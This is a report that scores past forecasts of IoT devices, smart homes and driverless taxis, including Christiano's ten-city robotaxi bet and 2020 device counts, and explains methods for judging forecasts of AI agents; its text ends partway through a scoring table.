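# How accurate past forecasts of connected devices, smart homes and self-driving cars were, and how to adjust forecasts of AI agents

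## Connected devices, self-driving cars and AI agents: what was being forecast

The Internet of Things consists of everyday and industrial objects that exchange data over a network, such as electricity meters, door locks, pumps, fridges and cars. Since about 2010, companies, analysts and engineers have forecast how widely it would spread, and when homes would run themselves and cars would drive with nobody at the wheel. Many of the forecast dates have passed, so those predictions can be compared with what happened. The results can help in judging similar forecasts now being made about AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

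These forecasts are harder to check than they seem because several of their key words changed meaning between the time of the forecasts and their target dates, and some never had a settled meaning. "Self-driving cars by 2020" could be right or wrong on the same facts, depending on what the reader takes a self-driving car to be.

### Connected devices and the smart home

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, sets the official definition of the Internet of Things. Its *Overview of the Internet of things* (2012) describes a global infrastructure that connects physical and virtual things so that advanced services can run on it. That definition is too broad for counting devices. ITU's definition of a single device, which also appears in its *Unleashing the potential of the Internet of Things*, is more useful to forecasters. It requires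 equipment to be able to communicate, but sensing, acting on its surroundings, and storing or processing data are optional. A parcel tag that only broadcasts its own number therefore counts as a device, as does a factory robot.

A smart home is a dwelling in which networked devices handle heating, lighting, locks and appliances. The term covers anything from a lamp that the owner switches off by phone to a house that needs no instructions, and the promises tended towards the ambitious end. *Internet of Things* (2018), an explainer by the digital-rights organisation Global Partners Digital, gives the standard examples of household equipment that switches on when the owner's car is a few minutes away and a fridge that orders more milk when it is running out.

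The difference between connected and autonomous devices matters for every forecast in this field. A thermostat is *connected* if it sends the room temperature to a phone, and *autonomous* if it controls when and how much to heat the house without anyone choosing the settings. A device can have either property without the other. A thermostat could learn a household's habits without a network link, and a networked one may only transmit readings.

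Porter and Heppelmann (2014) wrote about connected products for the Harvard Business Review in *How Smart, Connected Products Are Transforming Competition*. Michael Porter is a professor at Harvard Business School, and James Heppelmann was then chief executive of PTC, which sells software for making and running such products. A companion article, *How Smart, Connected Products Are Transforming Companies*, ranks the products' capabilities in four levels. The first is monitoring and the second is remote control. Together they allow algorithms to optimise how a product runs, and all three make autonomy possible, so that products "operate on their own".

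Many forecasts described devices that act on their own, such as fridges that restock themselves, but counted only network connections. There is an innocent reason for this. Manufacturers know how many units with a radio chip they have shipped, but nobody counts the thermostats whose owners have stopped adjusting them by hand. A forecast of the number of connected devices can therefore be accurate even if the devices never do what the forecast described, and it can be wrong even if they do.

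### Levels of driving automation

Cars have a better vocabulary, though most forecasters did not use it with much care. The usual scale comes from an association of engineers, in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5. Three of the levels matter most here:

- Level 2 requires the system to steer and control speed at the same time, while a human driver watches the road throughout and steps in whenever necessary.
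- Level 4 requires the system to do all the driving within stated conditions, and to bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong, with no expectation that anyone will take over.
- Level 5 requires the same on any road and in any conditions that a typically skilled human driver could manage.

(At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take the wheel on request.)

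The stated conditions are called the operational design domain. It may specify certain roads, speeds, weather, hours of the day or parts of a city, and a Level 4 claim means very little without it. SAE International points out that driverless shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades. A promise of "Level 4 by 2021" that named no domain was therefore, strictly, a promise of something that already existed.

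The scale is hard to use for judging forecasts for two further reasons. First, it applies to features, not whole vehicles, as Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains, so one car may offer Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 in a car park. Second, the manufacturer assigns the level. According to SAE International, no complete set of tests could verify it, because the level expresses what the designers intend. A prototype intended for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. A company could therefore report "Level 4 cars on public roads" years before any passenger could ride in one alone.

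SAE International advises against the terms "autonomous" and "self-driving". People use "self-driving" for a car with no driver present, a car whose driver is doing nothing, and a car that performs any part of the driving. The popular meaning has also changed over time, as Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every January since, describes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). The phrase first suggested a family car that would take its owner anywhere without further input, and it now suggests a taxi service with no driver. A forecaster who had the family car in mind would need to argue that the taxi counts as a success.

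### Driverless services and the people behind them

A driverless service offers the public rides within a set area with nobody at the wheel, usually with remote staff who can advise the car. The advisory role is disputed. SAE International distinguishes *remote driving*, in which a distant person steers and brakes in real time, from *remote assistance*, in which a distant person gives information or advice when the system meets a situation it cannot manage. In SAE's example of remote assistance, a car stops for a large object in its lane. A remote worker sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed, but the software does all the driving.

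Waymo, the Google sister company that runs the largest American service, describes its operation in these terms. Its *Fleet response* (2024) compares the arrangement to phoning a friend. *Advice, not control* (2026), also from Waymo, adds that the software may use or reject the advice and that staff do not continuously watch any car. It reports that about 70 staff are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles giving over 400,000 rides a week. That is roughly 43 cars per person on duty, or slightly fewer in practice because some of the fleet is always parked, which is too many for the staff to be secretly driving them.

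The cars may still depend on remote human help, and Brooks argues that they do. Companies do not publish how often their cars request help. Brooks believes it happens every few miles, and concludes that the services are somewhat less than Level 4, despite appearances. Brooks is wrong about this under SAE International's standard, which uses Level 4 vehicles as its examples of remote assistance. Brooks has a stronger case on what the public understood by the promise of self-driving cars, and on cost, because the economic appeal of a driverless taxi was that the operator would stop paying people to mind it.

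A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how dependence on remote staff can cause problems. Waymo's software can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a human first. With thousands of lights out at once, requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Remote advice also cannot move every car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a local police officer had to get into a Waymo at the scene of a shooting and drive it out of the way.

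So "driverless" can mean loosely that nobody sits at the wheel, or strictly that no human helps with the driving from anywhere. Whether several of the best-known forecasts came true depends on which meaning is used. Brooks found it inadequate to mark such cases simply right or wrong, and added a category to the scorecard, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived but still involve human help.

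### AI agents

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps, with little or no human direction between them. The tools may be a web browser, a company database, or a terminal in which the software runs code. For example, a chatbot that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, issues the refund and writes to the customer is an agent in this sense, but one that only drafts an email is not.

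There is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. Software that follows a fixed script could meet OpenAI's definition, which concerns the result for the customer, but fail Anthropic's, which concerns what happens inside the system.

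*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most workable criteria so far for counting AI agents. To qualify, a product had to work with minimal oversight, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, make changes in its environment, and adapt to new tasks. Staufer and colleagues screened 95 candidates and included 30, though they excluded some for reasons other than weak agency, such as a narrow purpose.

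*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving scale into six grades of autonomy for AI agents, from a system that depends wholly on its user to one that performs all tasks without oversight. It profiles a Waymo car as an agent, alongside chatbots and a Go-playing program. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead grades agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or, at the highest level, observer.

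Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, a point that forecasters of agents often miss. A developer can require a very capable model to seek approval before every action, or let a modest one run unattended on simple jobs. Forecasts of what agents will be able to do are therefore different from forecasts of what people will let them do alone, and one could be much more accurate than the other. An agent's autonomy level, like a car's, applies to the feature in use and not to the whole product. Staufer and colleagues found that ordinary chat may sit at the lowest level while the research function of the same product reaches the upper ones. They also found that business agents often run with no human involvement after a set-up in which human designers control every step.

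AI agents have a similar gap between connected and autonomous. A company can count every agent that a customer has switched on, but it is much harder to tell from outside how many of them finish work without someone checking each step.

### Demonstration, product, adoption

Forecasts also differ in the stage they refer to. A laundry-folding machine reaches the *demonstration* stage when it folds a shirt once at a trade fair, perhaps with an engineer helping out of sight. It reaches the *product* stage when people can buy it or use it, and the *adoption* stage when a stated share of people or firms use it, such as one household in ten. "Folding machines will arrive by 2028" could refer to any of these stages, and a listener who has just watched the demonstration is likely to think it means adoption.

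The stages can be years apart because each has different requirements. A demonstration has to work under conditions its maker chooses, while a product has to work wherever customers use it, at a workable price and with any permits the law requires. Adoption then depends on the habits and budgets of people who never asked for the product. Brooks similarly distinguishes the speeds of research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change across the economy, and blames much bad forecasting on people who treat these speeds as the same.

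Borderline cases need their own rules. At the start of 2026, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was giving free rides in parts of two cities to people who had gone through an application process, which is more than a demonstration but less than a product on general sale. For agents, Staufer and colleagues required public access and the ability to work off the shelf, which excluded tools that a company uses only internally. Adoption is defined even more loosely. They cite a mid-2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were *at least experimenting* with AI agents, which might include firms where only one employee was trying them.

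### Forecast, target, vision

The same sentence can also be a forecast, a target or a vision, depending on who says it and why. A *forecast* states what will happen, as when a market analyst says, "One household in ten will own a laundry-folding machine by 2032." A *target* states what the speaker aims to do, as when the manufacturer says, "We intend to ship our folding machine in spring 2028." A *vision* states what the speaker hopes for, as when the same manufacturer says on stage, "Nobody should have to fold laundry again."

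A fair record separates forecasts, targets and visions because they fail in different ways. A missed forecast means the forecaster misjudged the world. A company can miss a target because it ran out of money or changed its mind, and it may have made the target ambitious on purpose to hurry its engineers. A vision has no date, so it cannot be late. Speakers often blur these categories. When the head of a car company announces that its driverless cars "will be" on the road in four years, the statement is worded as a forecast, and investors and newspapers treat it as one, but the company can later say it was only a target. The original wording, including any conditions the speaker attached, usually shows which it was. If it doesn't, the record should note the ambiguity.

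### Why look at this record at all

The main reason for comparing these technologies with AI agents is that connected devices, smart homes and self-driving cars were all meant to act without supervision, as developers now intend agents to do. The US standards agency NIST, in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, describes agents as "capable of autonomous actions". In each case, the hard part is turning a system that usually works while someone watches into one that people will leave unsupervised.

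The other reason is that the forecasters often sell the product. Heppelmann's company sold software for connected products, and car executives set the dates for their own cars. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that Salesforce, a business-software company that sells agents, aimed to deploy one billion of them by the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues warn that industry estimates of agents' future value are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. Sellers may still be right, and may know things about the product that outsiders do not, but they rarely gain from announcing a late date.

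The comparison is open to doubt because agents are software. Nobody has to build a fleet or rewire a house to use one, and an improved version can reach every customer overnight. It would be a mistake to assume at the outset that the older forecasts were all too early or that, if they were, forecasts of agents must be too early as well.

Suppose a vendor forecasts that half of large firms will use agents for a given kind of work by the end of 2028. If forecasts for connected devices and self-driving cars were regularly too early, the reader might apply a *discount* and move the date to 2030 or beyond. If those forecasts were often far off, but some were too early and others too late, the reader might keep 2028 as the middle estimate and use a *wider range*, from 2027 to the mid-2030s. Neither adjustment may be justified if the errors had causes that agents do not share, or if the famous failures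 are a poor sample of all the forecasts people made.

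## Collecting and scoring dated forecasts

An old forecast usually survives as one sentence in a press release, conference slide or news story. To score it fairly, a collector has to turn that sentence into an entry that a second person could score the same way without asking questions. Writing the entry takes much more work than calculating the score.

### The record

Each entry lists the speaker, the speaker's stake in the outcome, the date of the statement, its exact wording, its type (forecast, target or vision), the stage it refers to (demonstration, product or adoption), the quantity, the date named, and the resolution rule (the test that decides whether the forecast came true).

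A speaker's stake depends on whether they gain from being believed or from being right, so "works for a car company" is too vague a description. An executive who promises driverless cars in four years gains from being believed now, through a higher share price and easier recruitment, and may have left the firm before the date arrives. Someone who bets money on the same event gains only if it happens. Market analysts fall somewhere between, because customers buy their reports long before anyone can check the forecasts, but a run of bad numbers may lose them customers later.

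A forecast's date should be the day the speaker made the estimate. Newspapers repeat estimates for years, and taking the date from a late repeat makes the lead time (from the day of the forecast to the date it names) look shorter than it was.

Resolution rules, which define what counts as a forecast coming true, cause the most trouble because few forecasters state them. Prediction markets do, and their rules can be stricter than a reading of the headlines. In June 2025 Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas. A collector working from headlines would have marked "Tesla will launch a robotaxi service this summer" as correct. But according to Fortune (2025), a bet on one prediction market required Tesla to open the service to all Austin residents, and only invited riders could hail a car. A week after the launch, market prices implied a less than one-in-three chance of a qualifying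 launch in July.

In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, the programmers Jeff Atwood and John Carmack staked $10,000, payable to a charity of the winner's choice, on whether cars meeting SAE Level 5 would be commercially available for passenger use in major cities by 1 January 2030. Carmack bet that they would. The bet specifies a date and a published standard, which is more than most forecasts do, but its terms leave unclear how many cities are enough and whether a taxi service counts or the car must be for sale. Level 5 also has no geographical limits, so a car that qualified in major cities would have to qualify everywhere else too. The result could therefore be disputed if a company calls its city taxi Level 5 in 2029.

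The prediction market Manifold used a better rule for its question *Will at least 10 world cities have a generally available self-driving taxi*. Each city had to have more than 300,000 inhabitants. No one but the passengers could be in the car, and no one could drive it remotely. Anyone had to be able to register and order a ride, with only the restrictions that a service like Uber would impose, although a shortage of cars was acceptable. A rule like this would prevent most of the disputes described later in this section.

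If a forecast came without a rule for judging whether it came true, the collector has to write one, preferably before looking up the outcome. If the wording allows both a loose and a strict test that are fair, it is better to write down both and score the forecast twice. Picking one after seeing the outcome lets the collector's opinion of the forecaster influence the score too much.

### Hits, copies and missing conditions

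Lists of the worst forecasts are the easiest place to find old ones, but they do not show how often forecasters were wrong. Suppose analysts made 100 forecasts about a product, 40 turned out badly, and journalists remember 20 of those. Someone who collects forecasts only from the journalists' articles will find a failure rate of 100% instead of 40%. Company histories are biased the other way because they mention the dates the company met.

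The remedy is to choose the source before reading it. A collector might take every dated statement in the annual reports of the ten largest carmakers from 2012 to 2018, including the dull ones. Forecasting tournaments do this by design, because the organisers set the questions and keep all the answers. *Good Judgment "Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations" Challenge* (Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, 2018) summarises a tournament about the car industry that the Wharton School ran with the forecasting company Good Judgment from July 2017 to August 2018. But a year-long tournament is best suited to questions that close soon, and the forecasts that most need checking had lead times of five or ten years.

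Copies are harder to spot. For example, one equipment maker might estimate the number of connected devices in ten years' time, and thirty consultancies, banks and ministries might repeat the figure in their slides. If the estimate was too high, counting it thirty times would make it look as if nearly everyone in the industry was too optimistic. It should be recorded once, under whoever made it first. An identical round number for the same year suggests copying. A firm that did its own calculation and reached a similar figure should get its own entry.

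A speaker may also repeat a forecast after its date passes. An executive who says "next year" five years running has made five dated forecasts, but all five probably came from the same mistake. One solution is to score all five but give each speaker equal weight in any average.

Reporters also drop conditions. For example, a manufacturer may say it hopes to sell its laundry-folding machine in one state in 2028 if regulators agree, and the headline becomes "Laundry robots by 2028". The headline leaves out the state and the condition and presents a hope as a forecast, so the collector has to find the original words.

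Reports of outcomes leave out conditions in the same way. On 1 September 2026 the technology site Engadget published a story by Holt (2026), *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*, about Denver, San Diego and Tampa. The next day Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that Waymo was opening rides gradually, after tens of thousands of people had signed up. Waymo did not announce until 14 October that anyone in San Diego and Tampa could use the app to get a ride. A collector who relied on the Engadget headline would have dated the public opening in those two cities about six weeks too early.

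### Scoring quantities

For a forecast of a number, such as how many devices will be in use, the basic score is a ratio:

ratio = forecast ÷ outcome

If an analyst forecasts 30 billion devices and the true figure turns out to be 15 billion, the ratio is 2. Another analyst who forecast 7.5 billion gets 0.5. Both were wrong by a factor of two, in opposite directions, yet the average of their ratios is 1.25, as if forecasters were 25% too high on the whole. Taking the logarithm removes the distortion:

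log error = log₂(forecast ÷ outcome)

In base 2, the two analysts' log errors are +1 and −1. Any base works, but base 2 is easy to picture because each whole unit is a factor of two. Averaging the log errors with their signs shows whether forecasters tended to forecast too high or too low, and averaging them without signs shows how far off they typically were. For these two analysts, the signed average is 0, so they had no overall lean, and the unsigned average is 1, so they were typically off by a factor of two.

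The ratio can flatter a forecast of something that already existed in large numbers. Suppose there were 10 billion devices on the day of the 30-billion forecast. The analyst expected 20 billion more and the world added 5 billion, so the forecast of *growth* was too high by a factor of four:

growth ratio = (forecast − starting figure) ÷ (outcome − starting figure)

Scores also need to account for lead time. If a ten-year forecast is twice the actual figure, the analyst's yearly growth multiplier was about 7% too high, since the tenth root of 2 is 1.07. The same error in a two-year forecast means the multiplier was 41% too high. All of these scores require the forecast and the outcome to count the same thing. For devices, this means checking whether both refer to the installed base (the devices in use) or to sales, and whether both include phones.

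### Scoring dates

For a forecast of a date, the score is the stretch factor:

stretch factor = (date it happened − date of forecast) ÷ (date named − date of forecast)

If a company said in January 2016 that its cars would go on sale in January 2020, and they went on sale in January 2022, the lead time was four years and the actual wait was six, so the stretch factor is 6 / 4 = 1.5. A factor of 1 means the event happened on time, and a factor below 1 means it happened early.

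Dividing the actual time by the forecast lead time puts short and long forecasts on one scale. A two-year delay gives a factor of 1.2 on a ten-year forecast and 3 on a one-year forecast. Because ordinary delays produce very large factors when lead times are very short, each score should appear with its lead time, and the median is a safer summary than the mean.

"By 2020" can mean before 2020 begins or before it ends. For a forecast made in January 2016, the lead time is then either four years or nearly five, and an event in January 2022 scores either 1.5 or 1.2. A collector can use either convention if it is applied consistently, but using the end of the year gives the forecaster the benefit of the doubt.

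### Forecasts that are still open

If an event has not happened yet, its forecast is unresolved, and the stretch factor has a known minimum that rises every day. Leaving these cases out until they can be scored would exclude the forecasts that have gone worst. Five invented examples show the effect. Every date is 1 January, and the scoring takes place on 1 January 2026.

| Forecast | Made | Date named | Happened | Stretch factor |
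|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2016 | 2020 | 2020 | 1.0 |
| B | 2016 | 2020 | 2022 | 1.5 |
| C | 2017 | 2022 | not yet | at least 1.8 |
| D | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 | 2.0 |
| E | 2017 | 2020 | not yet | at least 3.0 |

Without C and E, the median stretch factor is 1.5. Treating their minimums as final scores raises it to 1.8, which is still too low because their stretch factors can only rise.

Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they use a survival curve. Here the curve tracks the share of forecasts whose event has not yet happened, starting at 100%. It drops each time an event happens, in proportion to the number of forecasts still in play:

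- At 1.0 all five forecasts are in play and A's event happens, so four-fifths remain: 80%.
- At 1.5 four are in play and B's event happens, so three-quarters of the 80% remain: 60%.
- At 1.8 C leaves the calculation, because nobody knows what happens to it after that. The curve does not drop.
- At 2.0 only D and E are in play and D's event happens, so half of the 60% remains: 30%.

The median is 2.0, where the curve first reaches 50% or lower. Including the open forecasts has raised the typical delay from 1.5 to 2.0 times as long. Beyond 2.0 the curve stays flat at 30%, because E is the only forecast left and its event has not happened, so calculating an average would require guessing the rest of the curve.

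The method assumes that C will turn out roughly like the forecasts that stayed in play, which is doubtful if the company has cancelled the project. A cancelled project can instead stay in play to the end of the curve, counted as something that will never happen. In this example, three forecasts would then be in play at 2.0 and the curve would fall to 40% instead of 30%, but the median would still be 2.0.

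The calculation should also include forecasts that are not yet due. If an event forecast in January 2024 for January 2030 has not happened by January 2026, a third of the forecast lead time has passed, so the ratio of actual to forecast lead time will be at least 0.33. If a collector left out open forecasts like this one, the only forecasts not yet due that remained would be those whose events came early, and forecasters would look too cautious.

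### Scoring probabilities

When the speaker gave a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so an average above 0.25 is worse than having no opinion. The score only works for forecasts stated with a probability. A chief executive who says "our cars will be on the road by 2021" has not stated a probability of 100%, so giving that statement a Brier score of 1 would be unfair. The stretch factor suits such statements better.

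### Christiano's bet on ten cities

Early in 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher best known for work on training AI models with human feedback, bet at even odds that self-driving ride sharing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. His forecast is unusually easy to record because the bet had stated odds and a deadline. Nearly everyone he asked disagreed with him, so he made about a dozen similar bets.

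| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Paul Christiano, from outside the car industry, after 10 to 20 hours of looking into it |
| Stake | Money at even odds, which he would win only by being right |
| Date of statement | Early 2016; the probability dates from April 2016 |
| Wording | Self-driving ride sharing available in 10 US cities by July 2023 |
| Type | Forecast, with a 60% probability |
| Stage | Product |
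| Quantity | 10 cities |
| Date named | July 2023 |
| Resolution rule, loose | Ten US cities or markets where a company gives the public driverless rides, even if only by invitation |
| Resolution rule, strict | Ten of the 50 largest US cities where anyone can hail a driverless car |

The stated terms don't fully settle the rule. Some of the bets also required the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes, but the 60% forecast did not. The requirement that the cities be among the 50 largest comes from a follow-up forecast Christiano made in July 2023.

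He lost, because only Phoenix clearly qualified in July 2023. Even the most generous count anyone offered at the time was eight, and it included cities where Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had only announced a service or seemed likely to start one.

The dozen lost bets count as one forecast because, like the thirty copied slides, they all depended on the same event. The sceptics who took the other side at even odds showed only that they put the probability below 50%. It could have been 45% or 2%, so their Brier score could be anywhere from about 0.20 to almost zero.

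Christiano's own 60% scores 0.6², or 0.36. He lowered his estimate to between 50% and 60% in mid-2017 (0.25 to 0.36) and to below 50% by 2018 (under 0.25). Each of these estimates should have its own dated entry. In 2023, he thought he should have given 30% to 40% on the 2016 evidence. A forecast of 30% would have scored 0.09.

Does this mean that 30% was the right answer in 2016? The score cannot show that, since 10% would have scored 0.01 and a flat "never" would have scored 0. On a single event, the most extreme forecast on the winning side always does best. Christiano thinks 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, and a short calculation shows when that holds. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecaster who says *p* can expect this score:

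expected Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for being wrong about the chance, and the second is the luck in the event itself, which no forecaster can remove. If *q* was 35%, the middle of Christiano's revised range, then 10% and 60% are both 25 points away from it, and both have an expected score of 0.29. A forecast of 35% would have an expected score of 0.23. If the true chance was 20%, the 10% forecast would have been much better than the 60% one. Nobody can tell from one event what the true chance was, so Brier scores need a long list of questions before they show much about a forecaster.

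### Dating the tenth city

Ten cities did get driverless taxis in the end, so the bet also has a stretch factor, and this one depends on the reading.

Waymo accounts for nearly all of the relevant openings. At the start of 2025 it operated commercially in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix, according to Levin's *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. By that September it had added Atlanta and Austin, as Axios reported in *Waymo's self-driving robotaxis are coming to Nashville in 2026* (2025). Miami followed, and on 24 February 2026 Waymo announced Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, which brought the total to ten, according to Associated Press' *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026). On the loose reading, the date of that announcement is the one that counts. In the four new cities, Waymo would at first carry only a limited number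 of people who had its app, according to the same story.

For the strict reading, the date that counts is the one on which Waymo let in everybody else:

| City | Open to anyone | Running total | Total without Orlando |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix, San Francisco | before 2026 | 5 | 5 |
| Miami and Orlando | 15 April 2026 | 7 | 6 |
| Nashville | 25 June 2026 | 8 | 7 |
| Dallas | 4 August 2026 | 9 | 8 |
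| Houston | 20 August 2026 | 10 | 9 |
| San Antonio, San Diego, Tampa | 14 October 2026 | 13 | 12 |

The Florida date comes from Waymo's *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026) and a report by the Miami television station WSVN. The later dates come from Waymo's *From the road* (2026), a series of short notices. Taylor (2026) provides an independent check on the Houston date, reporting the next day in *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to anyone with the app in Houston* that riders no longer needed an invitation.

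Waymo's dated notices are a safer source than its summaries. On 8 July 2026, Waymo described a network of "over 10 cities" where anyone could download the app and hail a car. According to its notices, eight cities were open to everyone that day, because Dallas, Houston and San Antonio still had interest lists. Dating the tenth city from the summary would give a date at least six weeks too early.

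Whether Orlando counts depends on whether "the 50 largest cities" means cities proper or metropolitan areas. The city has a little over 300,000 people, too few for the top 50, but its metropolitan area is among the 25 largest. If Orlando counts, the tenth city was Houston, on 20 August; otherwise the total went from nine to eleven in October, when San Antonio and San Diego opened on the same day. Christiano seems to have meant metropolitan areas, since in 2026 he counted all eleven cities then on Waymo's website among the 50 largest.

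These dates cover Waymo only. Levin reported that Tesla was still running robotaxis only in Austin in March 2026, but it has since started services in several other cities in Texas and Florida, including Fort Worth, which Waymo does not serve. Counting Tesla could make the strict date some months earlier, depending on when Tesla dropped its own restrictions.

The table below gives the stretch factors for two forecasts by Christiano. The first, from April 2016, had a lead time of 87 months, to July 2023. In his July 2023 follow-up, he put his median (the date by which he thought the event was as likely as not to have happened) two and a half years away, in January 2026.

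| Reading | Tenth city | April 2016 forecast | July 2023 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten markets, some by invitation | 24 February 2026 | 118 ÷ 87 = 1.36 | 31 ÷ 30 = 1.03 |
| Open to anyone, metropolitan areas | 20 August 2026 | 124 ÷ 87 = 1.43 | 37 ÷ 30 = 1.23 |
| Open to anyone, city population | 14 October 2026 | 126 ÷ 87 = 1.45 | 39 ÷ 30 = 1.30 |

The wording of a forecast matters more when the lead time is shorter. For the 2016 forecast, the choice of reading hardly matters. Reaching ten cities took about 40% longer than the bet allowed, and that figure changes by no more than a few points between readings. The Brier score stays the same because the tenth city came after July 2023 on every reading. For the 2023 forecast, the same eight-month difference determines whether the forecast was almost exactly right or 30% late.

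The strict reading is closer to what Christiano meant. In July 2023 Waymo was carrying people from a waiting list in San Francisco, but he described it as only "close to offering public rides" there. In 2026 he was still waiting for the lists to end in some cities before he would call the follow-up forecast met. So 1.23 is probably the fairest score for it, or 1.30 for a reader who insists on city limits.

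The bets that required covering half of a city's commutes still seem to be open, but Waymo reports its service areas in square miles (50 in Nashville), which does not show how many commuters live and work inside them. If those bets had not come true by December 2026, their stretch factor is at least 1.47.

Scores for probabilities can be even more sensitive to how a forecast is read than scores for dates. Suppose someone in 2023 had given a 60% chance of reaching ten cities by July 2026. On the loose reading, this happened four months early, and the Brier score is 0.16. On the strict reading, it had not happened by then, and the score is 0.36, the same as Christiano's.

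## Scoring forecasts of the Internet of Things

In April 2010 Hans Vestberg, chief executive of the Swedish network-equipment maker Ericsson, told shareholders about a "vision of 50 billion connections by 2020" (Ericsson, *CEO to shareholders*, 2010). Dave Evans, chief futurist at Cisco, another network-equipment maker, predicted 25 billion connected devices by 2015 and 50 billion by 2020 in *The Internet of Things* (2011). Fifty billion became the best-known number in the field, and industry documents often repeated it unchecked, according to Brookings' *Sketching out the Internet of Things trendline* (2015), which compiled estimates from more than 30 sources.

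### What the forecasters included

The Ericsson and Cisco forecasts covered everything that goes online, including phones and computers. The market-research firm Gartner left out phones, tablets and PCs. Gartner (2013) forecast 26 billion devices for 2020, Gartner (2014) lowered this to 25 billion, Gartner (2015) to 20.8 billion and Gartner (2017) to 20.4 billion. The forecast of 40.9 billion in ABI Research's *The Internet of Things Will Drive Wireless Connected Devices to 40.9 Billion* (2014) covers only wireless devices but includes phones and PCs.

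Some of the largest forecasts include objects that never go online by themselves. The research firm IDC forecast 212 billion "things" for 2020 but expected only 30.1 billion of them to be connected, according to THE Journal's *212 Billion Devices To Make Up 'The Internet of Things' by 2020* (2013). The French firm IDATE forecast 80 billion, but 85% of those belonged to a category that included objects with no electronics of their own, which another device identifies by a barcode or radio tag, according to Digital TV Europe's *Eighty billion things to connect to internet by 2020*. That leaves about 12 billion machines and devices. The Brookings compilation also lists 200 billion "online objects" for 2020. People often credit this number to Intel, one of the compilation's sources, but Brookings does not match entries to sources. The number may be IDC's 212 billion, rounded.

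IBM made the most extreme forecast, one trillion connected devices by 2015. IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things* (2016) dates it to 2012, but it already appears in *mobile cloud computing 5 key trends* (2011), a repost of a trade article. In a set of slides, IBM (2012) calculated that a trillion would mean 100 objects for each of ten billion people. Cisco later put the 2015 total at 16.3 billion, about a sixtieth of IBM's number.

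### How analysts estimate the number of devices in use

According to IEEE Spectrum, analysts estimate the number of connected devices by collecting annual sales figures from manufacturers, subtracting a share for devices that people replace or throw away, and adding what is left from earlier years. Some also adjust for devices that never go online. Bill Morelli of the research firm IHS Markit estimated in 2016 that people switch on 90% of communications devices but connect perhaps half of the internet-capable devices in cars.

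Estimates of how many connected devices are in use depend heavily on assumptions about how long devices last and what share of buyers connect them. If manufacturers sell 100 million smart plugs every year, an analyst who assumes that a plug lasts five years and that half of buyers connect it will report 250 million in use. Another who assumes eight years and 90% will report 720 million from the same sales.

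Differences in scope matter even more. *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue* (Saunders, 2026) gives just over 4 billion IoT connections for 2025, while the research firm IoT Analytics gives 21.1 billion. Mary Saunders, of the consultancy Analysys Mason, is writing about the wireless connections that telecoms operators sell, two-thirds of which are in China. IoT Analytics includes devices on Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, which make up 56% of its total, according to IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025). Cellular connections make up 22%, or about 4.6 billion, so the two firms roughly agree on the part they both count.

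IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020* (2020) gives the most useful count for the end of 2020, 21.7 billion active devices. Of these, 11.7 billion were IoT devices and the other 10 billion were phones, laptops and other computers. The report came out in November, so its numbers include a forecast for the last weeks of the year. In September 2021 IoT Analytics reported that IoT devices were growing 9% to 12.3 billion, which implies that it had lowered its 2020 IoT figure to about 11.3 billion. Ericsson's own total in January 2020 was nearly 23 billion devices. The scores below use 21.7 billion and 11.7 billion, and the revision would raise them by only a few percent.

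### Scores for 2020

In the table, forecasts marked "all" include phones and computers, and the ratio is the forecast divided by 21.7 billion. Those marked "IoT" leave out phones and computers and are divided by 11.7 billion. The last column shows how much too high the forecaster's yearly growth multiplier was, with lead time measured to the end of 2020.

| Made | Forecaster | Billions in 2020 | Scope | Ratio | Too high per year |
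|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2010 | Ericsson | 50 | All | 2.3 | 8% |
| April 2011 | Evans, for Cisco | 50 | All | 2.3 | 9% |
| October 2013 | IDC | 30.1 | IoT | 2.6 | 14% |
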